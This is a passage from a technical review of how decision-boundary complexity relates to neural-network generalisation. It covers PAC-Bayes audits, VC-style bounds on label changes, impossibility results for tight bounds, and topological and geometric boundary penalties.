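The PAC-Bayes measure defined above was less sensitive to the optimiser and learning rate, but it barely distinguished an easy data set from a hard one. Zhang and Louis kept the architecture and training settings fixed and compared MNIST with CIFAR-10. MNIST is much easier, and test error falls faster on it as training data is added, but the PAC-Bayes measure had nearly the same values on both and fell at nearly the same rate. This may be because, apart from n and δ, the formula depends only on the size of the weights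 and the noise they can absorb. In the label-noise tests with 10,000 examples, the measure ranged from about 3.6 to 13. An error rate can't exceed 1, so at these values the measure is useful only for comparing networks.

Zhang and Louis compared measures by taking pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and calculating the typical ratio between the two networks' values of each measure. A ratio of 1 means the measure did not vary. They used three architectures on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random starting points.

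| Measure | Typical ratio at equal test error |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1.0 |
| PAC-Bayes, noise scaled to the weights | 1.1 |
| Inverse output margin | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes, as above | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from the starting weights | 4.1 |
| Product of the layers' largest stretching factors | about 10²⁸ |

The number of weights is perfectly stable here because training doesn't change it, but it predicts error poorly. The ratio also depends on the form of the measure. For example, squaring a measure turns a ratio of 3 into 9 without changing how it ranks the networks. The last figure is so large partly because that measure multiplies many layers together, and the table doesn't show which measures are most useful.

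### A bound on functions instead of weights

One PAC-Bayes bound passed the tests. It uses probabilities of functions, not of weights. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights labels every training example correctly. For two classes,

−ln(1 − error) < [ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (n − 1).

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set and, given that set, with probability at least 1 − γ for a function drawn at random from those that fit it. If n = 10,000, δ = γ = 0.05 and P = e^(−1000), the right side is 0.102 and the error is below 9.7%. Random labels would give a far smaller P. There are 2^10,000 ways to label the examples, so the average probability of a labelling is 2^(−10,000). With that value, the formula gives a limit of 50%, which is no better than guessing.

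The bound therefore distinguishes real labels from random ones. In the experiments, it rose steadily with label noise, ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order, and fell with more data at about the right rates. Zhang and Louis also rearranged the pixels of MNIST images. When they applied the same rearrangement to every image, a fully connected network's test error stayed near 3% and the bound at 14.2%. When they rearranged each image independently at random, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%.

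This stability comes partly from what the bound leaves out. Zhang and Louis estimate P with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes infinitely wide networks. The estimate depends on the architecture and the data but not on the optimiser or the learning rate, so it is the same for two training runs that produce different boundaries. It also leaves out feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal features to the data during training, and which can greatly affect how fast error falls as data is added. The bound therefore describes how well an architecture suits a data set, but not how complex a particular boundary is.

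A tight bound can also fail this kind of check. Zhang and Louis examined the PAC-Bayes bounds that Lotfi and colleagues derived in 2022 by compressing networks. These bounds are among the tightest known, but their complexity term hardly changed with the number of training examples. They tracked the test error mainly because they included the compressed network's training error, which was large.

### Applying the audit to the boundary

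None of the measures that Zhang and Louis list describes the decision boundary. Their "margin" is the lead in output scores, not the distance to the boundary, and so is the margin in the 2019 study, from which Dziugaite and colleagues took their measures. The fragmentation score and the constrained margin were tested on the competition's benchmark, but that test did not check whether they stay steady across networks with equal test error.

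Boundary measures avoid one of the failures completely. Zhang and Louis proved that, in networks where normalisation makes the output independent of the size of the weights, raising the learning rate exponentially and adjusting the weight decay can make the weights grow while leaving the function at each step unchanged. In their experiment, the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed near 10%. A region count would not have changed. Methods that search for the boundary with gradients are less reliable, because of the numerical failures that van den Beemt and colleagues found.

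There is also some evidence on the other tests. Without weight decay, the number of boundary pieces in Piwek and colleagues' networks settled while the weights kept growing, and the fragmentation score was higher with corrupted labels. But a measure can also be steady because it is insensitive. Li and colleagues' average region count hardly changed after epoch 20, although the gap almost tripled. An audit of region counts would need to compare networks from different optimisers that have the same test error, then check that the count changes when the error does.

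Common causes are a more serious problem. In Li and colleagues' experiments, as in the example of 27 networks, the learning rate may have separately lowered both the region count and the gap, and batch size and weight decay could act in the same way. The correlation among networks with the same learning rate would be more informative than the pooled correlation. The correlation among networks that differ only in their random starting point would be better still.

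Collections of networks that vary in only one setting are especially risky. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that the plain input margin predicted generalisation when only layer width changed, but did poorly on the competition's more varied networks. The close match between fragmentation and test error in the double-descent experiments also came from varying the width. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues warn against creating differences in generalisation by randomising different shares of the labels. A measure may do well on such a collection but fail on networks trained in the usual way.

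Researchers also have many choices in how they measure the boundary, including which lines or planes to use, how large a radius to search and which directions to allow. These choices can greatly change the result. In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, measuring the margin in the first hidden layer gave a correlation of 0.80 for one group of networks, while averaging over all layers gave 0.27. For another group, the first layer gave 0.58 and the average gave 0.78. Someone who tries several versions and reports only the best will overstate how well the measure works. Mouton and colleagues used the development groups to choose the rule for selecting the constrained margin's directions, then applied it to the final groups, so its score on the final groups is more convincing.

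A correlation with the generalisation gap also doesn't show why a network generalises poorly. Once a network fits its training data, the gap is its test error, which may be large because the network has memorised noise or because its architecture doesn't suit the data. A measure can also predict the gap by serving as a substitute test set. *Input margins can predict generalization too* notes that accuracy on artificial images from a separately trained generator is very predictive of generalisation, although this explains nothing about the network. The winning entry's averaged images may work partly in the same way, since they resemble new examples with known labels.

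The range of networks is narrow as well. The competition used convolutional networks without skip connections, on images no more than 32 pixels wide. The 2019 study used similar networks, and Zhang and Louis used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, a smaller convolutional network and fully connected networks. None of the three included transformers, the architecture behind language models. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, so there is no obvious straight line of valid inputs between two training examples, and a region count would need a new definition.

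### Changing the complexity alone

To test whether a measure reflects a cause, one can change it and see whether the error changes. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that chooses the boundary with the widest margin. The size of its weights gives a valid upper bound on its error. Doubling the weights after training doubles the bound but leaves every prediction, and therefore the error, unchanged. The size of the weights can therefore predict the error across training runs without causing it.

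Changing the boundary in this way always changes some predictions, but the effect on the error depends on where they change. In the mango example, one could cut 50 tiny holes in a corner of the square where no mango ever falls. The boundary would become far more complex, and the error would stay the same. Filling the hole around the single bad mango would simplify the boundary and lower the error. Editing a finished boundary therefore mostly shows which inputs the edit affects. It is more useful to ask whether training that favours simpler boundaries leads to better predictions.

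To test whether boundary complexity causes changes in test error, researchers could train many copies of one network on the same data, with the same settings and to the same final training loss. They would randomly assign each copy a penalty that favours simpler boundaries, a penalty that favours more intricate ones, or no penalty, and use several strengths of each penalty. They would then check that complexity had changed along lines or planes the penalty had not used, since a network might change its boundary only where the penalty was applied. They would also check that the margin, the sharpness and the size of the output scores had stayed about the same. If test error still rose and fell with complexity, that would be good evidence of a causal effect.

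A second experiment could vary the learning rate while adjusting the penalty to keep the region count constant. If a larger learning rate still reduced the error as much as before, its benefit could not come from reducing the number of regions.

Such experiments are difficult to interpret when they show no effect. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues point out that a penalty can make training harder, so it may not change the measure at all. The optimiser may also already favour simple solutions, in which case an additional penalty would change little. Pushing some copies towards more intricate boundaries helps with the second problem, because those copies should do worse if complexity causes errors.

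It is hard to change a boundary's complexity while keeping everything else constant. Sabanayagam and colleagues produced intricate boundaries by training on random labels before switching to the true ones, but this also greatly changed the sharpness. Straightening a boundary usually changes its distance from some of the data too, so researchers could easily credit simplicity with an improvement that came from a wider margin.

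## Generalisation bounds from boundary complexity

Even a well-tested correlation between boundary complexity and error may fail on new networks. A generalisation bound avoids this risk because it is a theorem that applies to every network meeting its conditions. It is easy to prove a bound that depends on the boundary and is low enough to be useful when each input is a single number, but this becomes much harder as the input dimension grows.

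### Label changes on a line

Consider all two-class classifiers on a line whose label changes at most k times along it. These classifiers can label any k + 1 points in every possible way, because k + 1 labels change at most k times. They cannot do this for k + 2 points, because alternating labels would need k + 1 changes. The class therefore has VC dimension d = k + 1.

If a classifier from this class labels all n training examples correctly, a standard theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

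error on unseen data ≤ (2/n) × [d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)],

where e is about 2.718.

The proof compares the training set with an imaginary second set of n examples. If a classifier in the class fits the training set but has a true error of ε, then with probability at least one half it makes at least εn/2 mistakes on the second set. The proof then pools the 2n examples and splits them at random into two halves. The chance that all of these mistakes fall in the second half is at most 2^(−εn/2). This event depends only on how the classifier labels the pooled examples, and the class can label them in at most (2en/d)^d ways. Multiplying this number by 2 × 2^(−εn/2) and setting the result equal to δ gives the bound.

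With 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the limits are as follows.

| Label changes allowed | Error is at most |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 115% |

The bound becomes vacuous at about 830 label changes. A network fitting random labels would have to change its label about 5,000 times, for which the formula gives 344%. The bound therefore distinguishes a simple pattern from random labels, which bounds based on the architecture alone cannot do. The formula does not include the network's size.

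### Choosing k after training

The formula assumes that someone fixes k before seeing the data. In practice, one would train a network first and then count its label changes. Using that count as k is not valid, because the 5% risk of failure applies to each value of k separately, and training might lead to a value for which the bound fails.

Dividing δ among all the possible values of k solves this problem. One can give each k a share of δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)), so the shares for k = 0, 1 and 2 are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of δ. The shares add up to δ, so all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. This adds a term, log₂((k + 1)(k + 2)), inside the square brackets. For k = 4 the term is 4.9, which raises the limit from 1.45% to 1.55%. For k = 1,000 it raises the limit by 0.4 percentage points.

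This lets classical theory use the complexity of a single trained function, even though one function on its own has VC dimension zero. One sorts the possible functions into nested classes, and the bound depends on the smallest class that contains the trained function. One must choose the sorting rule before seeing the data, and nothing in the mathematics favours sorting by label changes over any other rule. Sorting classifiers by a different property would give low bounds for different functions. The bound is useful only if a classifier with few label changes happens to fit the data, which is the kind of assumption about the learning problem that Sterkenburg and colleagues had in mind.

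### The cost of more inputs

With D inputs, the class of flat boundaries has VC dimension D + 1. If a flat boundary perfectly separated two classes of images with 3,072 input values, as in CIFAR-10, the formula would only bound its error at 79.5% with 50,000 training examples. For a single boundary point on a line, the bound with the same number of examples is 0.16%.

A second flat piece makes the bound vacuous. If the label depends on which side of each of two hyperplanes an image lies, the limit on the number of labellings is the square of the limit for one hyperplane, and the bound rises to 159%. The bound grows with the number of values needed to place each piece, about 3,000, whether or not images vary in all those directions. If only eight directions mattered, and one could fix them in advance, the bound for one flat piece would be 0.6%.

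Even with two inputs, a boundary with many pieces can make the bound too large to be useful. The adversarially trained networks of Piwek and colleagues had an average of 259 boundary pieces on the spiral data, with 600 training points. The class of boundaries with up to 259 pieces includes all convex polygons with that many sides, which can label 519 points on a circle in every possible way. The VC dimension of the class is therefore at least 519, and the formula gives a bound of at least 460%, compared with a measured error of 0.65%.

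### When training keeps the count low

Nothing so far explains why training leads to a boundary with few label changes. Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022), in *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, proved that it does in one simple setting. Each input is a number between −R and R. The true labels are given by the sign of the output of a network with one hidden layer of r units, so they change at most r times. A second network, usually much wider, learns from n examples by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

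In the first stage of the proof, the wide network has enough units in every interval of constant label to bring the average loss below 1/n. With the exponential loss, a single misclassified example would keep the average at 1/n or more, so the network then classifies every example correctly. In the second stage, the weights grow without limit while their proportions converge. Earlier work had shown that the proportions converge to those of a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights while keeping the output at least 1 on positive examples and at most −1 on negative ones.

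At such a point, each hidden unit's incoming weight and bias are weighted sums over the training examples that activate the unit and on which the network outputs exactly 1 or −1. Safran and colleagues used this to show that the network has at most a constant number of kinks across any run of consecutive training points with the same label. The final network therefore has at most 32r + 67 linear regions, however wide it is.

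The output crosses zero at most once in each linear region, so the number of label changes has the same limit. It follows that the error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

n ≥ C × [r log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)] / ε,

where C is a constant. For r = 4, the limit is 195 regions. Inserting 195 label changes and 10,000 examples into the formula for the line gives 32%, compared with 1.4% for a network with only the four true changes. Safran and colleagues say that they preferred a simple proof to smaller constants. Counting the label changes after training would probably give a lower limit, but their theorem guarantees in advance that the count cannot grow with the width of the network.

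A margin-based bound would not have worked here, because gradient flow may converge to a network that does not maximise the margin. Safran and colleagues give an example with two positive training points, at −4 and 4, and two hidden units. One unit stays inactive throughout, and the final sum of squared weights is twice that of another network that meets the same constraints.

Their conditions are far from ordinary practice. If four label changes divide the range from −1 to 1 into equal parts, the full theorem requires about 127,000 hidden units for δ = 0.05. This width does not depend on n, but the scale of the initial hidden weights does, and with 10,000 examples their standard deviation must be over a trillion. Some targets do require more than r hidden units, though. Safran and colleagues also proved that, for some target functions, a network with exactly r units has at least a one-in-four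 chance of never bringing its average loss on unseen data below 1/16.

### Boundary pieces with many inputs

Hu, Shang and Cheng (2020), in *Sharp Rate of Convergence for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, study a similar problem with inputs of any fixed dimension. Both classes may occur at the same input, and the best classifier chooses the more likely one. They assume that a ReLU network, the teacher, computes the difference between the two classes' densities, so the best boundary is the teacher's zero set. The student is the network that makes the fewest training mistakes among all networks of a given size, which is at least the teacher's size. Hu and colleagues bound the student's excess error, its error minus that of the best classifier.

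The analysis uses bracketing entropy to measure how many different boundaries the student could produce. A bracket is a pair of sets, one inside the other, whose volumes differ by at most t. A region fits the bracket if it contains the inner set and lies within the outer one. The bracketing entropy of a class of regions is the logarithm of the smallest number of brackets needed for every region in the class to fit at least one.

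One can bracket an interval between 0 and 1 by rounding its ends to a grid with spacing t/2, outwards for the outer set and inwards for the inner set. When t = 0.01, the grid has 200 cells, and about 20,000 brackets are enough. The entropy is the natural logarithm of this number, 9.9. Classifiers whose positive regions consist of many intervals have more ends to round, so their class has a higher entropy.

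With D inputs, the positive region of a ReLU network consists of polyhedra, and one rounds their corners. This is where the boundary pieces come in. At least D pieces meet at a corner, so s pieces have fewer than s^D corners. There are also no more pieces than linear regions, whose number is at most of order N^(LD) for L hidden layers of width N. Combining these limits, Hu and colleagues find that the entropy is at most of order

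N^(LD²) × D³ × [the larger of LD² log N and log(1/t)].

The size of the weights does not appear, because scaling a network's output does not move its boundary.

Let V be the volume of the region where the student and the best classifier disagree. Because the teacher is piecewise linear, the more likely class's advantage near the boundary grows roughly in proportion to the distance from it. Disagreement on a strip of volume V along the boundary therefore produces an excess error of about V². On a training set of n examples, chance changes the difference between the two classifiers' error rates by about √(V/n), which can hide any smaller excess error. Balancing the two by setting V² equal to √(V/n) gives V = n^(−1/3) and an excess error of n^(−2/3).

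If the classes do not overlap, one class is clearly more likely than the other right up to the boundary, so the excess error is about V. Setting V equal to √(V/n) gives an excess error of 1/n. For 10,000 examples, the two rates are about 0.2% and 0.01%, ignoring constants and powers of log n. Hu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on the first rate by more than powers of log n. They obtained the same rates for the hinge loss, which is easier to minimise than the number of mistakes.

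The number of inputs affects only the power of log n. Hu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why networks cope with high-dimensional data. But the power is large even in the simplest case of their proof, with two inputs, one hidden layer and a width proportional to log n, where the factor is about (log n)^5.3. For 50,000 examples, this factor is roughly 330,000, and its product with n^(−2/3) is 240. Ignoring the unknown constant, the product falls below 1 only at about 200 billion examples. The power grows with the square of the number of inputs, so the theorem gives no usable limit for images.

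Hu and colleagues also state that the teacher can be larger than the student if the teacher's boundary has far fewer pieces than the number of linear regions that Montúfar and colleagues' construction gives for the student. This step is doubtful because a student can have many more regions than parameters. With two inputs and two hidden layers of 30 units, it can have 104,850 regions but has only 1,051 weights and biases, so it cannot place many thousands of pieces independently.

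### A student that is too large

The theorem for the student network that makes the fewest training mistakes requires a fixed number of layers and a width that grows only as a power of log n. With a wider student, the entropy can be too large for the amount of data. Its main factor is N^(LD²), where N is the width, L the number of hidden layers and D the number of inputs. For two inputs and one hidden layer, this factor is N⁴, which exceeds 50,000 at a width of 15.

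The guarantee fails here, but that does not prove that a larger student predicts badly. We still have good reason to expect poor predictions if nothing else restrains the student. When the classes overlap, some training labels differ from the best prediction. A large enough student can minimise its training mistakes by cutting a hole around each of these points, as in the mango example. Tiny holes would do little harm, but minimising training mistakes does not favour tiny holes over large ones.

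Capping the size of the weights would not help, since the entropy does not depend on their size. Some other form of regularisation would be needed to encourage simpler boundaries. Hu and colleagues leave this to future work, including whether training by stochastic gradient descent encourages them automatically.

### Smooth boundaries need far more data

An older theory assumes a smooth boundary instead of one with a few flat pieces. In 1999, Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov studied boundaries on which one coordinate is a smooth function of the others. Let β be the degree of smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded. As Hu and colleagues report the result, the best possible excess error with overlapping classes of the kind above is of order

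n^(−2β / (3β + D − 1)).

The exponent of n now depends on the number of inputs. The table compares the result for boundaries of smoothness β = 2 with the teacher–student result, leaving out powers of log n.

| Boundary | Power of n | Extra data needed to halve the excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, 2 inputs | −0.57 | 3.4 times as much |
| Smooth, 10 inputs | −0.27 | 13 times as much |
| Smooth, 100 inputs | −0.04 | 80 million times as much |
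| ReLU teacher, any number of inputs | −0.67 | 2.8 times as much |

The difference comes from the bracketing entropy, which grows like t^(−(D−1)/β) instead of log(1/t) because approximating a curved surface more closely takes more flat pieces. With ten inputs, β = 2 and t = 0.01, the first expression is a billion and the second is 4.6. As β increases, the surface becomes easier to approximate, and the power in the convergence rate approaches the −2/3 of the teacher–student result. Hu and colleagues thus avoid most of the slowdown from extra inputs by assuming that the true boundary has few pieces. Whether this is true of real images is an open question.

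### Occupied regions and effective width

Patel and Montúfar left the connection between linear regions and error on unseen data to future work. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues make such a connection for regression, where the network predicts a number, in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026). They keep the training inputs fixed and treat only the noise in the labels as random. In their proof, they consider how much the predictions would change if one redrew the noise in a single label. If the predictions hardly change, the network has fitted little of the noise.

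For Gaussian noise of variance σ² and training with weight decay, Kharel and colleagues prove, under some regularity conditions, that

average gap ≤ √(8σ²RK/n) + 2σ²K/n.

R is the average training loss (half the mean squared error), and K is the average effective dimension, roughly the average number of independent directions in which the trained network's predictions respond to the labels. If K = 100, n = 10,000, σ² = 1 and R = 0.5, the average gap is at most 0.22. For comparison, the noise alone contributes 0.5 to the loss on new labels.

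Linear regions enter through the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. If C balls of radius s cover the gradients at all the training inputs, then

effective dimension ≤ (C + s²/λ) / γ²,

where λ is the strength of weight decay and γ depends on the curvature of the loss. An activation region is a set of inputs that switch on the same hidden units. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is a linear function of the input within each of these regions. A few balls are therefore enough if the training inputs occupy few regions and the gradient changes slowly inside each one. Regions without training data add nothing to the bound, unlike in a count over the whole input space.

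The bound applies only to new labels for the same inputs, not to new inputs. Kharel and colleagues also measured the number of occupied regions rather than proving that it is small. In an experiment with 2,048 training inputs, the number was orders of magnitude below the network's 51,712 weights. However, 2,048 inputs can occupy at most 2,048 regions, so the count had to be at least 25 times smaller than the number of weights. The bound is useful only if the count is small compared with the number of training examples.

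A limit on the number of regions may also be too high to be useful. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) analysed regression with infinitely wide one-hidden-layer networks, trained by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay and a small amount of added noise. As this noise vanishes, the hidden units line up in a finite number of directions, so a network of finite width can compute the same function. This effective width is at most 2P − 1, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups, one of which may be empty. For ten points in the plane, no three on a line, P is 46 and the limit is 91 units.

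This limit does not rule out memorising, because with n training points on a line it allows 2n − 1 kinks, more than enough to fit any labels. Liang and colleagues warn that limiting only the effective width or the number of linear regions often fails to give a non-vacuous bound. Their own limit grows with the training set, and functions with few regions can still differ greatly. For instance, c × max(0, x) has two linear regions for every positive c, but increasing c can make its squared error arbitrarily large.

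Safran and colleagues could get a classification bound from regions alone because changing c doesn't change any predicted label and because their limit depends on r instead of n. For regression, Liang and colleagues consider the steepness of the learned function a more promising basis for a bound, and they prove that weight decay limits this steepness.

### Why no measure of the boundary can be tight everywhere

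A bound is tight if it is close to the true error, and uniformly tight if it is tight for every training method and data distribution. Gastpar and colleagues proved that no bound computed only from the training set and the learned function can be uniformly tight for overparameterised networks. In their setting, a network is overparameterised if there are too few training examples for any method to learn every pattern the network could express.

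Suppose a network can label a set of 20,000 images in every possible way, and training it on 10,000 examples drawn at random from the set returns a function h that fits them. If h is the true labelling, its error is zero. But the true labels of the images outside the training set could instead be coin tosses unrelated to h. At least half of the images are outside the training set, and h would get about half of those wrong, so its error would be about 25% or more. Someone who sees only h and the training set cannot tell these two cases apart, so any estimate of the error will be off by about 12.5 percentage points or more in one of them.

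It would be an extraordinary coincidence for h to be exactly right under most training methods, but not under a method that already favours h. An estimate computed from h and the training set cannot take the method into account. Gastpar and colleagues show that, in this setting, any such estimate that usually recognises the accurate functions must fail for about half of the combinations of training method and true labelling.

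The theorem covers the number of boundary pieces, the region count, the boundary's area and curvature, and the margin, because all of them can be computed from the learned function and the training set. Even a complete description of the boundary would not be enough to determine the generalisation error, because the same boundary can be right for one set of true labels and wrong for another. Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem also covers PAC-Bayes measures of flatness and many bounds based on weight norms, though they acknowledge that others may disagree.

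The bound for classifiers on a line is valid but not always tight. If the true label changes 1,000 times and a network reproduces every change exactly, its error is zero but the bound is 115%. With four changes, the bound is close to the true error because 10,000 examples are plenty for such a small class.

Taking the training method into account helps only partly. In one of Gastpar and colleagues' examples, an input is a list of D numbers from 0 to 10, and its label is a weighted sum of them, modulo 11, with unknown weights. Any two such rules disagree on 10/11 of the inputs, so a learned rule is either perfect or wrong on 91% of them. With fewer than D examples, several rules fit the data. A training method that prefers certain rules whenever they fit will be perfect if the true rule is one of them, but the training data could look the same if it is not. For such methods, any estimate of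 the error can miss by at least 45 percentage points with a probability above 40%, and guessing 0 or 91% at random would do little worse. This second result applies to estimates that involve retraining, such as the data variability of Lei and colleagues.

Gastpar et al. see two ways to obtain uniformly tight bounds: state which data distributions the bound covers, or make explicit assumptions about the training method that exclude cases where the bound would be loose. Safran et al. and Hu et al. restrict the distribution by assuming that a small network determines the true labels or the best boundary. Gastpar et al.'s theorem doesn't rule out a bound that is tight for a particular method on a particular data set. It also doesn't rule out a measure that ranks ordinary image networks correctly, since that requires neither tightness nor success on every distribution.

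A held-out set of labelled examples gives an error bound that doesn't depend on the boundary's complexity. With 10,000 examples, the measured error is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error with at least 95% probability. But as Gastpar and colleagues point out, this kind of bound gives little insight into why a network generalises, which is the main reason to want a bound.

### Estimates are not bounds

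These bounds need an exact count or an upper limit, but most measurements of image networks come from samples, and putting a sampled value into a bound can give an absurd result. The ResNet18 networks of Li and colleagues averaged about 3.3 regions per segment after training, or between two and three label changes. With k = 3 and n = 50,000, the formula for the line gives an error of at most 0.3%, but the average gap was about 32 percentage points. The formula does not apply to these networks because it assumes that all inputs lie on one line.

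A better theorem of the same type cannot rely on the average region count alone. In the earlier construction with data on a sphere, a network can memorise random labels with an average of only two regions per segment, so a useful bound would need further assumptions about the data or the training method. The theorem of Li and colleagues makes assumptions about training, but it bounds the region count rather than the error.

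Sampling also tends to underestimate a boundary's complexity, because a search can miss part of the boundary. A generalisation bound needs a guaranteed upper limit on complexity, but the tube volumes of Burfitt and colleagues are only lower limits.

The bound proved by Kharel and colleagues contains averages over all possible label noise, but a single trained network provides only one value of each averaged quantity. They therefore substitute these single values for the averages. The resulting "plug-in" scores closely tracked the observed generalisation gaps on artificial and real data. However, the scores are estimates, and the theorem does not guarantee that the gap of any particular network stays below its score.

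## Penalties that act on the boundary directly

Piwek and colleagues argue that training should penalise the complexity of the decision boundary, but they wrote in 2023 that there were no practical algorithms for doing so. Counts of pieces or regions take a lot of computation, and they also give training no useful gradient. A count stays the same under small enough changes in the weights and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Adding it to the objective would therefore not change the course of training.

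The earlier network with one input illustrates the problem. Write its last term as b, so that

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + 2 max(0, x − 4) + b.

The network has three boundary points for any b between −2 and 0, and one for any b below −2. At b = −1, a small change in b leaves the count at three. But the height of the peak at x = 2 is 2 + b, which changes smoothly and reaches zero at b = −2, where two of the boundary points meet and vanish. A penalty on the square of this height would push b down towards −2. Most of the proposed penalties replace a count with a smooth quantity like this.

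### Surface area and the volume of a graph

The boundary's area usually changes smoothly with the weights. Varshney and Willsky (2010) added this area to the training loss, and *Total Variation and Euler's Elastica for Supervised Learning* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2012) reports that the resulting classifier was competitive with support vector machines. Lin and colleagues used a penalty from image processing that penalises the boundary's curvature as well as its area.

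Bai, Rosenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Class Probability Estimation via Differential Geometric Regularization*, moved the penalty from the boundary to the function behind it. Their classifier estimates the probability of each class at every input. Plotted over the input space, these probabilities form a surface called the graph, and the penalty is the graph's volume. Overfitting makes the probabilities swing rapidly, which increases the volume. With one input and a single probability p(x), the volume is just the length of the curve:

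length = ∫ √(1 + p′(x)²) dx.

A probability that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 10 has a graph of length 10.05, while one that stays near 0 and then jumps to 1 has a graph of length 11. If both pass 1/2 at the same input, they have the same boundary but different penalties, so the penalty fails the invariance test. It comes closer to measuring the boundary when the classifier is confident almost everywhere, because each jump then adds about 1 to the length. With more input dimensions, the extra volume is roughly proportional to the boundary's area.

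Bai and colleagues use a geometric flow to minimise the sum of the training loss and this volume. They start with equal probabilities for all classes, so the graph is flat. At each step, the training points pull the graph towards their labels, while the volume term moves it in the direction of its mean curvature, as surface tension flattens a soap film. They would have preferred to penalise curvature itself, but that requires third derivatives and an even more complicated gradient.

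The classifier combined Gaussian bumps centred at the training points and was not a deep network. On eight small data sets from the public UCI repository, it had a lower error than a form of kernel logistic regression with a standard norm penalty on six, and a lower error than the 2010 area penalty on all eight. On 1,000 photographs of materials, with 4,096 features each, its accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 46.4% for a support vector machine. With 1,000 bumps, its error on MNIST was 2.74%, compared with 3.6% for an older network with the same number of bumps.

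### The cost of removing a loop

In *A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2018) penalise extra components of the decision boundary, such as closed loops around a few training points. Their example has two input features and a boundary with three components, a U-shaped curve and two loops of similar size. They define a component's robustness as the smallest change in the classifier function f that removes it, measuring a change by the largest amount f moves at any input.

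Two changes to f can remove the left loop. The first fills the loop by raising f above zero everywhere inside it, which means changing f by 0.55, because the lowest value inside is −0.55. The second merges the loop with the U-shaped curve by cutting a channel of negative values between them. The easiest route for the channel crosses a saddle, the lowest pass between the two, where f is 0.21, so merging means changing f by 0.21. The loop's robustness is the smaller change, 0.21. The other loop looks much the same on a map of the boundary, but its robustness is 0.83.

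The algorithm pairs minima with saddles as if water were rising over the landscape of f. A pool appears at each local minimum. When two pools meet at a saddle, the algorithm pairs that saddle with the higher of their two minima, and the combined pool keeps the lower one. If the minimum is below zero and its paired saddle is above zero, the pool is still separate when the water reaches zero, so the pair corresponds to a component of the boundary. Running the procedure on −f finds positive islands in negative surroundings. This pairing comes from persistent homology, a part of topology that tracks the levels at which such features appear and disappear. A component's robustness is the smaller of |f| at the minimum and |f| at the saddle.

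The penalty is the sum of the squared robustness values of every component except the most robust, which is left out because a boundary needs at least one component. In the example, the penalty is 0.21² + 0.83² = 0.73.

Its gradient is hard to compute, because the minima and saddles have no formula and they move when the weights change. Chen and colleagues therefore evaluate f at a fixed set of points, link neighbouring points, and interpolate linearly along the links. The minima and saddles of this piecewise-linear substitute always lie at the chosen points. A small enough change in the weights w does not alter the order of the values at these points, so the pairing stays fixed. If p is the point that determines the robustness of a component, then

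gradient of the penalty = Σ over components of 2 f(p) × ∂f(p)/∂w.

This formula holds unless two values are equal. For the left loop, gradient descent lowers the saddle towards zero until the channel opens. Where filling a loop takes a smaller change, gradient descent raises the minimum instead.

The penalty also has some weaknesses. Its push is proportional to f(p), so it is about four times as strong on the loop with robustness 0.83 as on the less robust one, and only the training loss works against removing a loop that reflects a real pattern. Halving f everywhere cuts the penalty to a quarter without moving the boundary, so this penalty fails the invariance test too. A boundary in one piece incurs no penalty, even if it has 50 folds.

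### Small gains on small data sets

For two inputs, Chen and colleagues used a grid of 300 × 300 points. With three inputs, the same spacing would need 27 million points, so for data with more inputs they used the training examples, linked in a nearest-neighbour graph with three neighbours per point. The penalty can then detect an island only if it contains a training example.

The classifier in the experiments was kernel logistic regression, a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps passed through a logistic function, with no hidden layers. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, a 2023 survey, nevertheless describes the penalty in terms of neural networks, and notes that the penalised model usually did best. The table gives some of the classifier's error rates with ordinary norm penalties, the nearest equivalent of weight decay, and with the topological penalty.

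| Data | Examples | Inputs | Norm penalty | Topological penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons, 20% of labels perturbed | 1,000 | 2 | 19.50% | 19.40% |
| Congress | 435 | 16 | 4.12% | 4.58% |
| Molecular biology | 106 | 57 | 19.10% | 12.62% |
| Breast cancer | 286 | 9 | 29.00% | 28.31% |
| Vertebral | 310 | 6 | 12.56% | 12.24% |
| Kidney cancer | 243 | 166 | 31.38% | 26.81% |
| Brain scans | 1,092 | 19 | 34.07% | 33.24% |

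The topological penalty had a lower error than the norm penalty on 11 of the 14 data sets, tied on two and had a higher error on one. The margins were mostly small. The average error fell from 17.2% to 16.9% on the six artificial data sets and from 13.9% to 12.6% on the six UCI data sets. The paper prints averages of 21.63% for the norm penalty on the artificial data and 11.80% for the topological penalty on UCI, but these do not match the rows of its results table and make the gains look larger. Most of the UCI gain came from the molecular biology data, where the error fell by 6.5 percentage points, or about seven examples. Without that data set, the average UCI gain was 0.3 points.

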